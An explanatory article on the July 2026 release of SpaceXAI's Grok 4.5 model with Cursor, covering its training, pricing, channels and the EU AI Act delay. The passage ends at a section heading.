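# Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, Cursor and the API: the July 2026 rollout and the delay in the European Union

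## What was released in July 2026, and by whom?

Grok 4.5 is a large language model for programming and office work. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of the rocket company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI trained the model jointly with the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor that SpaceX had agreed to buy three weeks before the release. From the first day, customers could use Grok 4.5 in Cursor, in Grok Build (SpaceXAI's tool for programmers, where it became the default model) and through the SpaceXAI console (a web portal for developers building the model into their own software). Customers in the European Union could not use it through any of these. SpaceXAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), that it expected EU availability in mid-July, and its filing under EU rules gives 14 July as the date the model entered the EU market.

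Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. In the Reuters report *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, Singh distinguishes input tokens, the text, code or other data that a customer sends to the model, from output tokens, which the model generates in reply. AI companies usually charge a separate rate for each. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call on another. To use Grok 4.5 this way, a developer gets a key from the console, a secret string that identifies the account, and sends it with each request over the internet. SpaceXAI's sample request is a few lines long and asks the model to find the bug in a one-line function that computes a median. The developer gets a written answer and has to do the rest. A coding agent combines the model with software that can open and change the project's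 files, run commands, check the results and try again until the task is finished.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus was rival company Anthropic's top model family until shortly before the launch, as Axios' *Scoop* noted that day. SpaceXAI's own charts showed Anthropic's newer Fable model ahead of Grok 4.5, and the company did not claim to have the strongest model on the market.

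Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 in one set of figures published by SpaceXAI and trailed it in another. On DeepSWE 1.0, a test of software engineering tasks, the company reported 62.0% for Grok 4.5 and 55.8% for Opus 4.8, with each model running in its own maker's agent software. On DeepSWE 1.1, for which a separate firm, DataCurve, ran the models in the same agent, Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored 59%. The two versions of the test may differ in other ways, so the choice of agent may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who planned to call Grok 4.5 through the API, without Grok Build, had reason to look at the DeepSWE 1.1 figures first.

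Grok 4.6 replaced Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI's newest model in August. tbreak lists Cursor, Grok Build, the SpaceXAI API and three outside services (OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare) among the places that offered Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 followed. Cursor describes it as another joint product with SpaceXAI, with a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and a longer training run on tasks that take many hours.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

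SpaceXAI began as xAI, Musk's AI startup and the original developer of the Grok models. xAI's *Latest news* (2026) includes a notice, dated 2 February 2026, that SpaceX had acquired the company. According to Singh, Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI.

The company adopted the name SpaceXAI gradually. SpaceX was already using it in April, but the company launched Grok Build in May as xAI. Although the Grok 4.5 announcement of 8 July used SpaceXAI throughout, the company's EU filing of the same date names the provider as xAI LLC, so anyone searching European documents for SpaceXAI may miss it. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported on 4 October that Musk was adopting President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", and coverage from late November onwards uses SpaceXSI.

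Cursor is made by Anysphere, a San Francisco startup that most people call Cursor. It launched the assistant in 2023 and won a large following among professional programmers. xAI had no comparable business, but it had computing power through SpaceX. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes it as an AI venture with limited business adoption that had gone through a series of job cuts and restructurings.

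SpaceX (2026) announced on 21 April that SpaceXAI and Cursor were working together on AI for coding and "knowledge work", meaning office and research tasks. Cursor would contribute its product and its access to expert software engineers, and SpaceX would contribute Colossus, a supercomputer that it rated as equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX also disclosed that Cursor had given it the choice, later in the year, of buying the company for $60 billion or paying $10 billion for the joint work. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), from Cursor's law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes two arrangements made at the same time, an option agreement for the purchase and a partnership to speed up model training.

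SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, in an all-stock deal. It had made its Wall Street debut only the week before (WTOP, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026), so it could now pay with publicly traded shares. SpaceX also said that day that SpaceXAI had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months" and would soon release the model, which turned out to be Grok 4.5, in both Cursor and Grok Build.

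The purchase closed on 14 August, five weeks after the launch. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, which implied a value of $60 billion for the company. SpaceX's accounts show a lower purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in equity awards that depend on employees' future service. Anysphere still exists as a SpaceX subsidiary.

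Some launch reports described SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor as complete. Axios, for example, called Grok 4.5 SpaceXAI's first release since "acquiring" Cursor, but SpaceX had only agreed to acquire it. On 8 July, and while EU customers were waiting, SpaceXAI and Cursor still belonged to separate companies with a training partnership and a pending merger. Each made its own announcement to its own customers.

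### How the two companies trained Grok 4.5

Both companies published accounts of the training, and the two are reasonably consistent. Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore be very large while doing only a fraction of the possible computation for each token, which helps keep it fast and cheap to run.

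The work began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. SpaceXAI says it used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips and put much of its effort into removing duplicates from the data, scoring documents for quality and selecting material by subject. Axios reported that the chips came from the same pool of computing capacity that SpaceXAI was leasing to Anthropic and Google, two companies it was trying to catch up with.

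Training then continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, according to *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, an announcement on Cursor's user forum. The data records how people work with code and software tools in the editor. Cursor's longer launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, explains that the model could learn from finished software and from the exchanges between developers and agents that led to it. This data was probably the hardest ingredient for SpaceXAI to get elsewhere. Cursor had earlier trained its own model, Composer 2.5, as a coding specialist. For Grok 4.5 it deliberately used a broader mix, with research papers, science and mathematics problems and other office work.

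The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. SpaceXAI reports using hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering problems, graded by automatic checks and other AI models. A single attempt could last for hours, so the company built the system to keep learning on the other machines while the slowest attempts finished.

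A model learns little from tasks of this kind once it can solve them, so Cursor designed problems that even the leading models failed. Its engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the practice environment around it. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build.

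Cursor also disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's in-house test. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of its launch post and said it had removed the data for future models.

Neither launch post gives the model's parameter count or the total computation used to train it. The pSecond figure matters in the EU, which uses training computation as a test for which models are subject to extra duties. The posts also leave some doubt about whose model Grok 4.5 was. SpaceXAI called it "SpaceXAI's smartest model" and said it had trained it "alongside Cursor"; Cursor called it "our most intelligent model". Cursor had plainly done more than resell the model, but SpaceXAI made the EU filing.

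### The name "Grok Build"

The name "Grok Build" has covered more since the end of November 2026 than it did when Grok 4.5 launched. The original Grok Build is a coding agent that runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. xAI released it in mid-May 2026, at first only to subscribers of its SuperGrok Heavy plan, as ProPakistani's *xAI's New Coding Tool Is Built to Rival Claude and Codex* (2026) reported. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes the early beta as open to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers.

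On 8 July, Grok 4.5 became the default model in Grok Build, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. For a complex job, the user can have the agent write a plan first, then approve it, comment on single steps or rewrite it before work begins. Grok Build then shows each code change as a "diff", a view of the lines added and removed. It can also split a large job among subagents working in parallel, or run unattended inside a script.

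On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, the name its terminal tool already had. Ehsan quotes the company's assurance that "the core app experience is unchanged", including the choice of models from other developers. The terminal tool remains available alongside the editor. It keeps its old interface but now runs on Cursor's agent software and has gained models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). From 7 December, teams that call the agent from workplace services such as Slack or GitHub have to type @Build instead of @Cursor.

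Articles from December may use "Grok Build" for the program called Cursor in July. In accounts of the July launch, the two are separate products from separate companies, so a statement about EU access to one may not apply to the other.

### The EU AI Act

Cursor staff attributed the delay in Europe to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems or models there. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A model that writes code, drafts legal documents and fills in spreadsheets would probably qualify. Systemic risk is the danger that the most capable of these models could cause serious harm on a large scale, for instance to public health or security.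 If the Act classes a model as carrying this risk, its provider has extra duties, including notifying the European Commission. Placing a model on the Union market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free, and many of a provider's duties are tied to that moment. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and deals with their providers.

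## Where could people use Grok 4.5 at launch, and on what terms?

Grok Build and Cursor subscribers used Grok 4.5 through their plan's usage allowance, while SpaceXAI's API customers paid per token. Several other companies began offering the model in the first days or over the following weeks. These terms applied in the EU only once access opened there.

### Grok Build

A programmer installs Grok Build with one command, opens a terminal in the project's folder and types "grok". On first use, the program opens a browser for sign-in. SpaceXSI's current manual, *Grok Build*, suggests starting with the request "Explain this repo". The agent then reads the project's files, shows each step as it runs and summarizes the code.

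Grok Build blocks every edit while the user is still reviewing a plan, according to xAI's June product page, *Grok Build*. If a request is ambiguous, the agent asks a short multiple-choice question and works the answer into the plan. Each subagent has its own context window (the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once). Subagents can also work in separate copies of the code so that parallel jobs do not overwrite each other.

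Grok Build came with SuperGrok ($30 a month), X Premium Plus ($40) and SuperGrok Heavy ($300). Amplifying's *Grok Build*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists these prices and notes that xAI had not published usage quotas for any of the plans. SpaceXAI also advertised free use of Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and Cursor "for a limited time", without saying when the offer would end or how much use it covered. For unattended runs in scripts, users signed in with an API key and paid by the token.

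Before the launch, Grok Build ran on grok-build-0.1, a coding model from May. Documentation from 28 June, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/overview.md* (2026), still names it as the tool's model. From 8 July, Grok 4.5 was the default. Users could still switch models by typing "/model" and a name, or set a different default model, including one from another company, in a settings file.

The new default cost more for anyone paying by the token. SpaceXAI charged $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for grok-build-0.1, so the input price doubled and the output price tripled. The older model remained available through the API. But on launch day, SpaceXAI replaced references to grok-build-0.1 and the general-purpose grok-4.3 throughout its documentation and recommended Grok 4.5 for both chat and code, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)*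 (2026).

SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July, a week after the launch (SpaceXAI, *Grok Build is Now Open Source*, 2026). The Apache 2.0 licence lets other people use and modify the code. The published code covers the agent's main loop, its tools for reading and editing files, the terminal interface and the system for adding extensions. It does not include Grok 4.5, so a developer who compiles the program still has to connect it to a model, either through an API or on their own hardware. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of Rust code.

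The release came during a privacy scandal. Users had discovered that running Grok Build in a folder could upload the whole folder to the company's cloud storage. One user who had started it in their home directory reported that it uploaded their SSH keys (which give access to other computers), their password database and their photos. Musk promised to delete everything, and the company disabled the uploads. It also said that on 12 July it had stopped retaining users' data by default. Willison presumes that SpaceXAI published the code to regain trust.

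SpaceXAI said it had respected the choice of users who turned uploading off, but Amplifying describes uploads that happened regardless of the privacy settings. The company reset every user's usage limits on the day it released the code.

### Cursor

Cursor offered Grok 4.5 on all its plans and in its desktop editor, web and iOS versions, command-line tool and SDK (a software development kit for building Cursor's agent into other programs). Users could choose high, medium or low effort, depending on how much computation they wanted the model to spend on a task. Cursor also added safeguards because of the model's cybersecurity abilities and doubled the included usage on individual and team plans for the first week.

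It was less clear which allowance the model used up. Individual subscribers had one for Cursor's own models, called "Auto + Composer" until Cursor renamed it the first-party pool that month, and another, the API pool, for models from outside companies. The first-party pool was considerably larger. A forum user advised others on the Ultra plan to aim for about $1,200 of usage from it and about $450 from the API pool. A subscriber would run out of Grok 4.5 much sooner if Cursor charged it to the API pool.

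Cursor's launch post puts Grok 4.5 in the first-party pool, as does an early reply in the company's feedback thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!* Users then saw their API usage rise. Cursor told one user that they had reached their API limit and moved them to the older Composer 2.5 model, although they had plenty of Auto + Composer allowance left. A later reply confirmed that Grok 4.5 "draws from the API Usage Pool currently". Another user found that its usage counted against the Auto + Composer allowance when it ran as a subagent.

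Cursor later told users that, after a test that afternoon, Grok 4.5 "should now be pulling from the first-party model pool". The distinction did not apply to enterprise customers, who have a single pool for all models. One user reported that when Grok 4.5 started subagents that should have used the same model, Cursor launched GPT subagents instead and charged them to the API pool. These changes affect comparisons between early reports of what Grok 4.5 cost in Cursor.

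Users also noticed that Cursor limited the context window to 256,000 tokens, although SpaceXAI offered 500,000 through the API. One user found that Max mode, Cursor's setting for longer contexts, did not raise the limit, and asked the company why. The lower limit matters mainly for large codebases and long sessions, where an agent has to keep many files and earlier steps in context. Cursor has since listed a 500,000-token option for Grok 4.7, alongside a standard window of 256,000.

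Cursor lets customers connect their own API keys for some models and pay the model's developer directly. It did not allow this for Grok 4.5, because it counted the model as its own. Some customers had set up a key for another service, which Cursor attached to their Grok 4.5 requests, and the requests failed with the message "This model does not support custom API keys." Staff advised them to turn off the custom key and web address in the settings, then turn them back on when they returned to the other service. A developer with a SpaceXAI key could use it in Grok Build or in their own software, but needed a Cursor plan to use the model in Cursor.

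### API prices

Developers who called Grok 4.5 directly through the API paid $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for prompts under 200,000 tokens. xAI's price list, *Models*, gives higher rates for longer prompts and a discount for cached input, which is text the server has recently processed and can reuse. Cursor's price list included the fast variant, but SpaceXAI's did not.

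| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| Prompt of 200,000 tokens or more | $4.00 | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| Fast variant, in Cursor | $4.00 | No separate price given | $18.00 |

The long-prompt rate applies to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens. A prompt of 199,000 tokens costs about $0.40, and one of 200,000 tokens costs $0.80. Osmani warned developers about this in *Notes on Grok 4.5* during launch week, since agents working on large codebases often go over the threshold. He advised them to budget for the context they would really use.

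The cached price probably fell from $0.50 to $0.30 after the launch. LLM Reference listed it at $0.50 on 9 July, and CloudPrice's *Grok 4.5* still had that figure on 17 July. SpaceXAI's documentation had no fixed price table on launch day. The company added cached and long-prompt rates to its tables on 14 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026), and a copy of the price list from August has $0.30. The outside listings may have been wrong, but their figure matches what SpaceXAI later charged for Grok 4.6 and 4.7.

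Caching matters a great deal for agents. AWS Marketplace's *Grok 4.5* explains that input tokens include the conversation history as well as the new question, so an agent that works in many steps sends much of the same text repeatedly. The discount is not guaranteed. SpaceXAI's launch guide for developers, *grok-4.5*, recommends labelling each conversation with a cache key so that its requests go to the same server. Without the key, customers often pay the full input price.

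Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 20 requests of 20,000 input tokens each, for a total of 400,000, and none of the input comes from the cache. It writes 16,000 output tokens along the way. That is close to the average of 15,954 that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.5 on each task in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. At the standard rate:

- Input: 0.4 million × $2 = $0.80
- Output: 0.016 million × $6 = $0.096
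- Total: $0.896, or about $0.90

At Cursor's fast rate, the input costs $1.60 and the output $0.288, for a total of about $1.89. The fast variant therefore costs slightly more than twice as much for this job. SpaceXAI put the model's normal speed at 80 tokens per second, but Cursor did not give a speed for the fast variant in its launch post, so customers had to try it to find out how much faster it was.

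Sending all 400,000 input tokens in a single request would trigger the long-prompt rate and bring the standard total to about $1.79. If the job were sent as the 20 short requests and 300,000 of the tokens came from the cache at $0.30 per million, the total would drop to about $0.39. The same job can cost over four times as much depending on how the developer's software arranges its requests.

Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) compared the price with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sol, the most powerful, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Luna, the cheapest, cost $1 and $6. At the same token counts, the bug-fixing example would cost $2.48 with Sol and about $0.50 with Luna. But models need different numbers of tokens for the same job, and this was a large part of SpaceXAI's case for Grok 4.5. The company reported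 that Opus 4.8 used 67,020 output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, about 4.2 times as many as Grok 4.5. Output makes up only about a tenth of the bill in the bug-fixing example, so even a large cut in output tokens would reduce the total less than better caching would.

### Other API terms

Developers could set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high (the default), but they could not turn reasoning off. The model accepted text and images and replied in text. It could also search the web and X, run code and call functions in the developer's own software. SpaceXAI allowed up to 150 requests per second and 50 million tokens per minute.

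Customers who wanted their requests handled sooner could ask for priority processing at twice the standard token price. SpaceXAI charged the premium only when it confirmed in the response that the request had received priority.

SpaceXAI's Batch API, a cheaper but slower way to submit large numbers of requests together, was not available for Grok 4.5. Tech Dev Notes recorded a change to the documentation on 14 July, under which the service would reject batch requests for the model. A few days later, CloudPrice was listing batch rates for Grok 4.5 at half the normal price, but SpaceXAI's documentation is the better guide, so customers had no reason to count on the discount.

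### Gateways, GitHub Copilot and AWS Marketplace

Some developers use models through a gateway, a service that gives them one account and one API for models from many companies. SpaceXAI's launch guide listed OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks as gateways that carried Grok 4.5. OpenRouter's *xAI* gives 8 July as the release date, with the same $2 and $6 prices and the full 500,000-token context. SpaceXAI was the only company hosting the model for OpenRouter's customers.

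In *Grok 4.5 now available on AI Gateway*, Vercel promised to charge the provider's price with no markup or platform fee, even for customers who brought their own key. Customers could redirect requests from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 without changing their code, but this would have raised their token prices because SpaceXAI charged less for Grok 4.3 ($1.25 and $2.50).

SpaceXAI also made Grok 4.5 the default in its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Office workers who didn't need a terminal or a code editor could use the model most directly through these add-ins.

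GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began gradually rolling out Grok 4.5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, on 28 July. The model was offered on the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. Customers could select it in Visual Studio Code, JetBrains, Xcode and several other programs, with a context window of up to 500,000 tokens. GitHub charged for usage at the provider's list price. On Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to enable the model before employees could use it.

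By 13 August, companies could buy access to the API on AWS Marketplace, which sells outside software through Amazon cloud accounts. Buyers paid $100 for a one-month contract and received credits in a SpaceXAI account, which they spent at the normal token rates. The payment was non-refundable unless the law required a refund. The listing was mainly a different way to pay for the same API, which can help a company that has already approved Amazon as a supplier.

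Grok 4.5 was not available in the consumer Grok apps at launch, and SpaceXAI gave no date for adding it in its launch post. Axios noted that the company was pitching the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. Grok subscribers could still use it on 8 July through Grok Build.

| Channel | Date in 2026 | Price basis | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | 8 July | SuperGrok, X Premium Plus or SuperGrok Heavy plan; token rates with an API key | Unpublished quotas on subscription plans |
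| Cursor | 8 July | Allowance in every plan; $2/$6 standard and $4/$18 fast per million input/output tokens | 256,000-token context; no customer API keys |
| SpaceXAI API | 8 July | $2/$6; double for prompts of 200,000 tokens or more | 500,000-token context; no batch requests |
| Office add-ins | In the launch guide | No separate price given | Word, Excel and PowerPoint only |
| Gateways | 8 July on OpenRouter; four others in the launch guide | $2/$6 on OpenRouter and Vercel | 500,000-token context on OpenRouter |
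| GitHub Copilot | From 28 July | Provider's list price, by use | Off by default on Business and Enterprise plans |
| AWS Marketplace | By 13 August | $100 one-month contract, paid out as credits | Needs a SpaceXAI account; generally no refunds |
| Consumer Grok apps | No date in the launch post | None given | Not a launch channel |

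## What did users in the EU see, and what were they told?

Cursor customers in the EU did not see Grok 4.5 in the list of models. Several thought this was a bug, and Cursor staff explained on the company's forum that the model was not yet available in the EU. SpaceXAI gave an expected date but no reason for the delay. The only explanation from either company came from Cursor staff, who said that the AI Act required a notification.

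### The missing model in Cursor

Within about two and a half hours of the launch, a customer asked in Cursor's feedback thread how to force the model list to refresh. Restarting the program and refreshing the models tab had not helped. A staff member replied, "Are you in the EU?" The customer had not noticed the EU restriction.

A Windows user reported the same problem in a bug report, *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*. The user was running a version of Cursor built the day before the launch, had clicked "Refresh" without result, and marked the fault as one that made Cursor unusable. Another customer guessed that the model was missing because they both lived in Europe. Cursor replied that this was "almost certainly" the explanation and that no refresh or update would bring up the model until access opened in the EU. Other models, including Composer 2.5, still worked.

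In a later report, *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings*, a Mac user with a version built on 12 July searched for "Grok" in the settings and got an empty list. Staff suggested clearing the search, restarting the program, and signing out and back in. They also asked whether the user was in the EU, in which case none of this would help. The user had not given a location, so the cause may have been an ordinary fault.

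The list was empty, so the search found no older Grok models either. Cursor had removed its documentation for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1 on launch day, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's help pages. If Cursor also withdrew the models that day, EU customers would have had no Grok model in the editor.

Cursor followed its normal practice in not showing a notice. Its *Regions and model availability* explains that models with location restrictions do not appear in the program. It suggests choosing another model, letting Auto pick an available one for each request, or connecting an API key from the model's developer. The last option did not work for Grok 4.5 because Cursor did not accept customers' keys for it.

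Customers who read the documentation were more likely to learn of the EU delay. On the evening of 8 July, Tech Dev Notes recorded a new Cursor page about Grok 4.5 with a passage on EU availability. Cursor's German-language launch page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, was misleading by comparison. A copy from 12 July described the model as "available today" and advertised double usage for the first week, without mentioning the EU. Many of its readers were presumably in Germany or Austria, where they could not use the model.

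### Travellers and VPN users

The block seems to have depended on where customers were when they used Cursor, not where they lived. One customer still saw no Grok models after updating to the latest version. When a Cursor staff member asked whether they were in the EU, the customer replied that they were based in California "but traveling in the area for the week". The staff member said this explained the missing models.

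Another customer, who was in the EU, reported reaching the model through a VPN (a service that routes internet traffic through a server that may be in another country). They posted a usage record from 9 July showing about 483,000 tokens on the fast variant of Grok 4.5. The two cases suggest that Cursor judged location by the user's internet connection, though Cursor did not describe its method in these replies.

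A third customer, who said only that they were outside the US, asked whether Cursor would ban them for trying the model through a VPN. Staff answered that Cursor would not generally ban anyone for using a VPN unless the activity was abusive, such as account sharing or credit card fraud. The reply did not cover whether the companies' terms allowed people in the EU to use the model this way.

### Grok Build, the API console and the gateways

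SpaceXAI said in a note near the end of its launch post, below the sample code, that Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the EU "in any SpaceXAI products or the API console". The note covered Grok Build and, on a plain reading, the add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It did not cover Cursor, which announced the restriction itself.

No EU customers seem to have publicly described what happened in Grok Build or the console. The model may have been missing from the menu, as it was in Cursor, or requests for it may have failed with an error. It is also unclear which model Grok Build used by default in the EU that week. The most likely candidate is the previous default, grok-build-0.1, since SpaceXAI restricted only Grok 4.5 in its note.

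It is also unclear whether EU users could access Grok 4.5 through gateways, which SpaceXAI did not mention in the note. On OpenRouter, SpaceXAI hosted the model itself, so it could have refused requests from the EU if OpenRouter passed on where they came from. Whether it did is undocumented. An EU developer who saw the model listed by a gateway on 8 July could not be sure that it would work or that SpaceXAI permitted its use in the EU.

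GitHub Copilot customers avoided this problem because GitHub began rolling out Grok 4.5 on 28 July, two weeks after the 14 July EU market date in xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

### The UK, Switzerland, Norway and other countries

SpaceXAI and Cursor both said the restriction applied to the EU, and neither mentioned the UK, Switzerland or Norway, which are not members. Taken literally, this meant customers in those three countries could use the model from 8 July. There seem to be no public reports from customers there of either using Grok 4.5 in the first week or finding it blocked.

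Chizhik (2026), in *Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked*, wrote on 10 July that teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland would have to wait, which suggests that the delay also covered Switzerland. But Chizhik gives no evidence that anyone in Switzerland had lost access, and writes elsewhere in the article that the model was immediately ready for use outside the EU. German-language trade publications often treat the three countries as one market, so Chizhik may have meant that market rather than Switzerland specifically.

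Norway is harder to judge from the wording alone. It belongs to the European Economic Area and so adopts much of the EU's law on products and services, which means a company could decide to treat it like an EU country. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor said whether it had treated Norway this way.

A customer in Armenia, also outside the EU, reported in the forum thread *Grok 4.5 Down* that every variant of Grok 4.5 failed with the same error from the provider, even in a new chat, while Composer 2.5 worked normally. The cause is unclear, but the problem was probably different from the one in the EU, since this customer could select the model and EU customers could not see it.

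### The discounted first week

Cursor doubled its usage allowance for the first week after launch, which some customers described as a 50% discount. EU customers were locked out when the offer began. One subscriber to Ultra, a high-usage plan, wrote that it was "pretty messed up" to pay for the plan and be blocked "during the exact week its price is discounted".

A staff member replied that the restriction was an EU regulatory requirement and that Cursor was doing everything it could to provide the model soon. They added that Ultra customers would have "a TON of included usage" even without the promotion, but did not offer to extend the promotion or run it again in the EU.

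If the promotion lasted seven days from 8 July and EU access in Cursor opened on 14 July, EU customers got about one day of it. They also missed the start of SpaceXAI's limited-time offer of free use.

In Cursor's *This model provider doesn't serve your region*, a staff member told customers affected by an earlier regional block that they could claim a refund for the current billing month. Those customers saw an error message when they tried to use a restricted model, and the staff member described the restriction as a change. EU customers in July 2026 had a weaker claim to a refund because they kept all their existing models and only went without a new one. Their complaint about the promotion was still fair, because they paid for the same plans as everyone else and most of the extra usage expired before they could use it.

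### The dates and reasons that the companies gave

SpaceXAI did not explain the delay when it gave its mid-July estimate, and it did not mention the AI Act or any other law in the launch post.

Cursor gave a looser estimate in its forum announcement the same day, saying that the model would become available in the EU "in the coming weeks". It gave no reason for the delay there either. The two estimates are compatible, but mid-July was about a week away, while a customer who had read only Cursor's announcement could reasonably have prepared for a month without the model. Cursor later added a line saying that Grok 4.5 was "now available everywhere", but left the old estimate directly before the new line.

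The explanation came out piecemeal, in replies to customers. One customer asked why Grok 4.5 wasn't available in the EU at release when every other new model had been. A staff member replied in the feedback thread that Cursor wanted to offer the model worldwide but had to "comply with some notification requirements before making new models available". This reply did not name a law, but the answer to the Ultra subscriber, further down the same thread, attributed the requirement to the EU.

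In a separate bug report, *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, staff attributed the delay to "notification requirements under the EU AI Act" and repeated the estimate of "the coming weeks". They cited the Act's notice requirements again in another report, *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings*. These two replies are the most specific explanation either company gave, but they don't include which article of the Act applied, what the notification had to contain or when the company had sent it.

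The staff member who answered the Californian traveller wrote instead that Grok 4.5 was "in the process of being accepted in the EU". A customer could easily have concluded that an EU authority was examining the model and would decide whether to allow it. In a notification, the provider only informs the Commission and does not ask for permission. The other staff replies refer to notification or to a regulatory requirement, so "accepted" was probably loose wording in a quick forum answer. Whether the Act required anyone to wait after notifying is a separate legal question.

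It is also unclear which company had to notify. Cursor's staff wrote that "we" had to comply, which may have meant both partners, but the EU filing names xAI LLC as the provider. Because of the joint training, Cursor's staff were in a good position to know why the model was late. However, the filing suggests that the legal duty they described belonged mainly to SpaceXAI, which did not confirm their account in its launch post.

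Some customers found the explanation incomplete. One asked Cursor staff how all the other AI companies had avoided delaying their models in the EU. The customer said Musk was promising a new Grok every month, so a delay of a few weeks could leave EU users half a version or more behind each time. The customer also asked whether every future Grok and Composer model would arrive one version late. A duty to notify could explain why Cursor and SpaceXAI had paperwork to do, but not why they had not finished it before the launch.

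### Press reports, Musk and the European Commission

Most of the launch coverage reported the restriction without explaining it. Singh and Engadget gave the mid-July estimate, and Axios wrote only that the model was not yet available in the EU. Singh and Axios also mentioned that OpenAI had delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but they had no comparable explanation from SpaceXAI for the EU delay.

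Chizhik went further and stated as fact that the reason was the AI Act's compliance obligations for particularly capable models. The article cites no source for this and also notes that SpaceXAI had given no detailed reason. Chizhik may have read the forum replies or worked out the likely cause independently, so the article is not a second confirmation of what Cursor's staff said.

The case that the AI Act caused Grok 4.5's delay in the EU rests on statements by Cursor's staff, which were consistent across several threads. A reader might also have suspected the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. When xAI's earlier Grok 3 model was unavailable in Europe, MSPoweruser's *Why is xAI's new Grok 3 model not available in Europe?* discussed that law among the rules that slow down new technology there.

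Musk does not seem to have commented publicly on the EU delay. In the remarks that Axios quoted on launch day, he compared Grok 4.5 with its competitors and did not mention Europe. SpaceXAI does not appear to have added to the two sentences in its launch post.

The European Commission has made no known statement about the delay either. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard reports that in late July he found no public reaction from the Commission or the AI Office to xAI's published summary of the model's training data. He cautions against reading their silence as approval or criticism. He was looking for responses to the summary, not the week-long block, but he found nothing from either body that would confirm or contradict Cursor's explanation.

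## Did the AI Act require SpaceXAI to wait?

The AI Act did not require SpaceXAI to get approval before releasing Grok 4.5 in the EU. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, but it can do this months before the release and does not have to wait for an answer. However, it must finish some other work before the model enters the EU market. SpaceXAI had also signed one chapter of a voluntary code, which includes a deadline two weeks before market entry. The company probably held the model back because it had not completed all these steps in time for 8 July, although it could have started them earlier.

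Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain the main rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that enter the EU market after that date.

| Article | Subject | When the provider has to act | Does anyone have to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | The test for systemic risk | Nothing to file; the label applies once the model meets the test | No |
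| 52 | Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it | No, but the Commission decides on requests for an exemption |
| 53 | Documentation, copyright policy and training-content summary | By the EU release, with updates afterwards | No |
| 54 | A representative in the EU | Before the EU release | No |
| 55 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | From the moment the model meets the test, both before and after release | No |

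### The threshold for systemic risk

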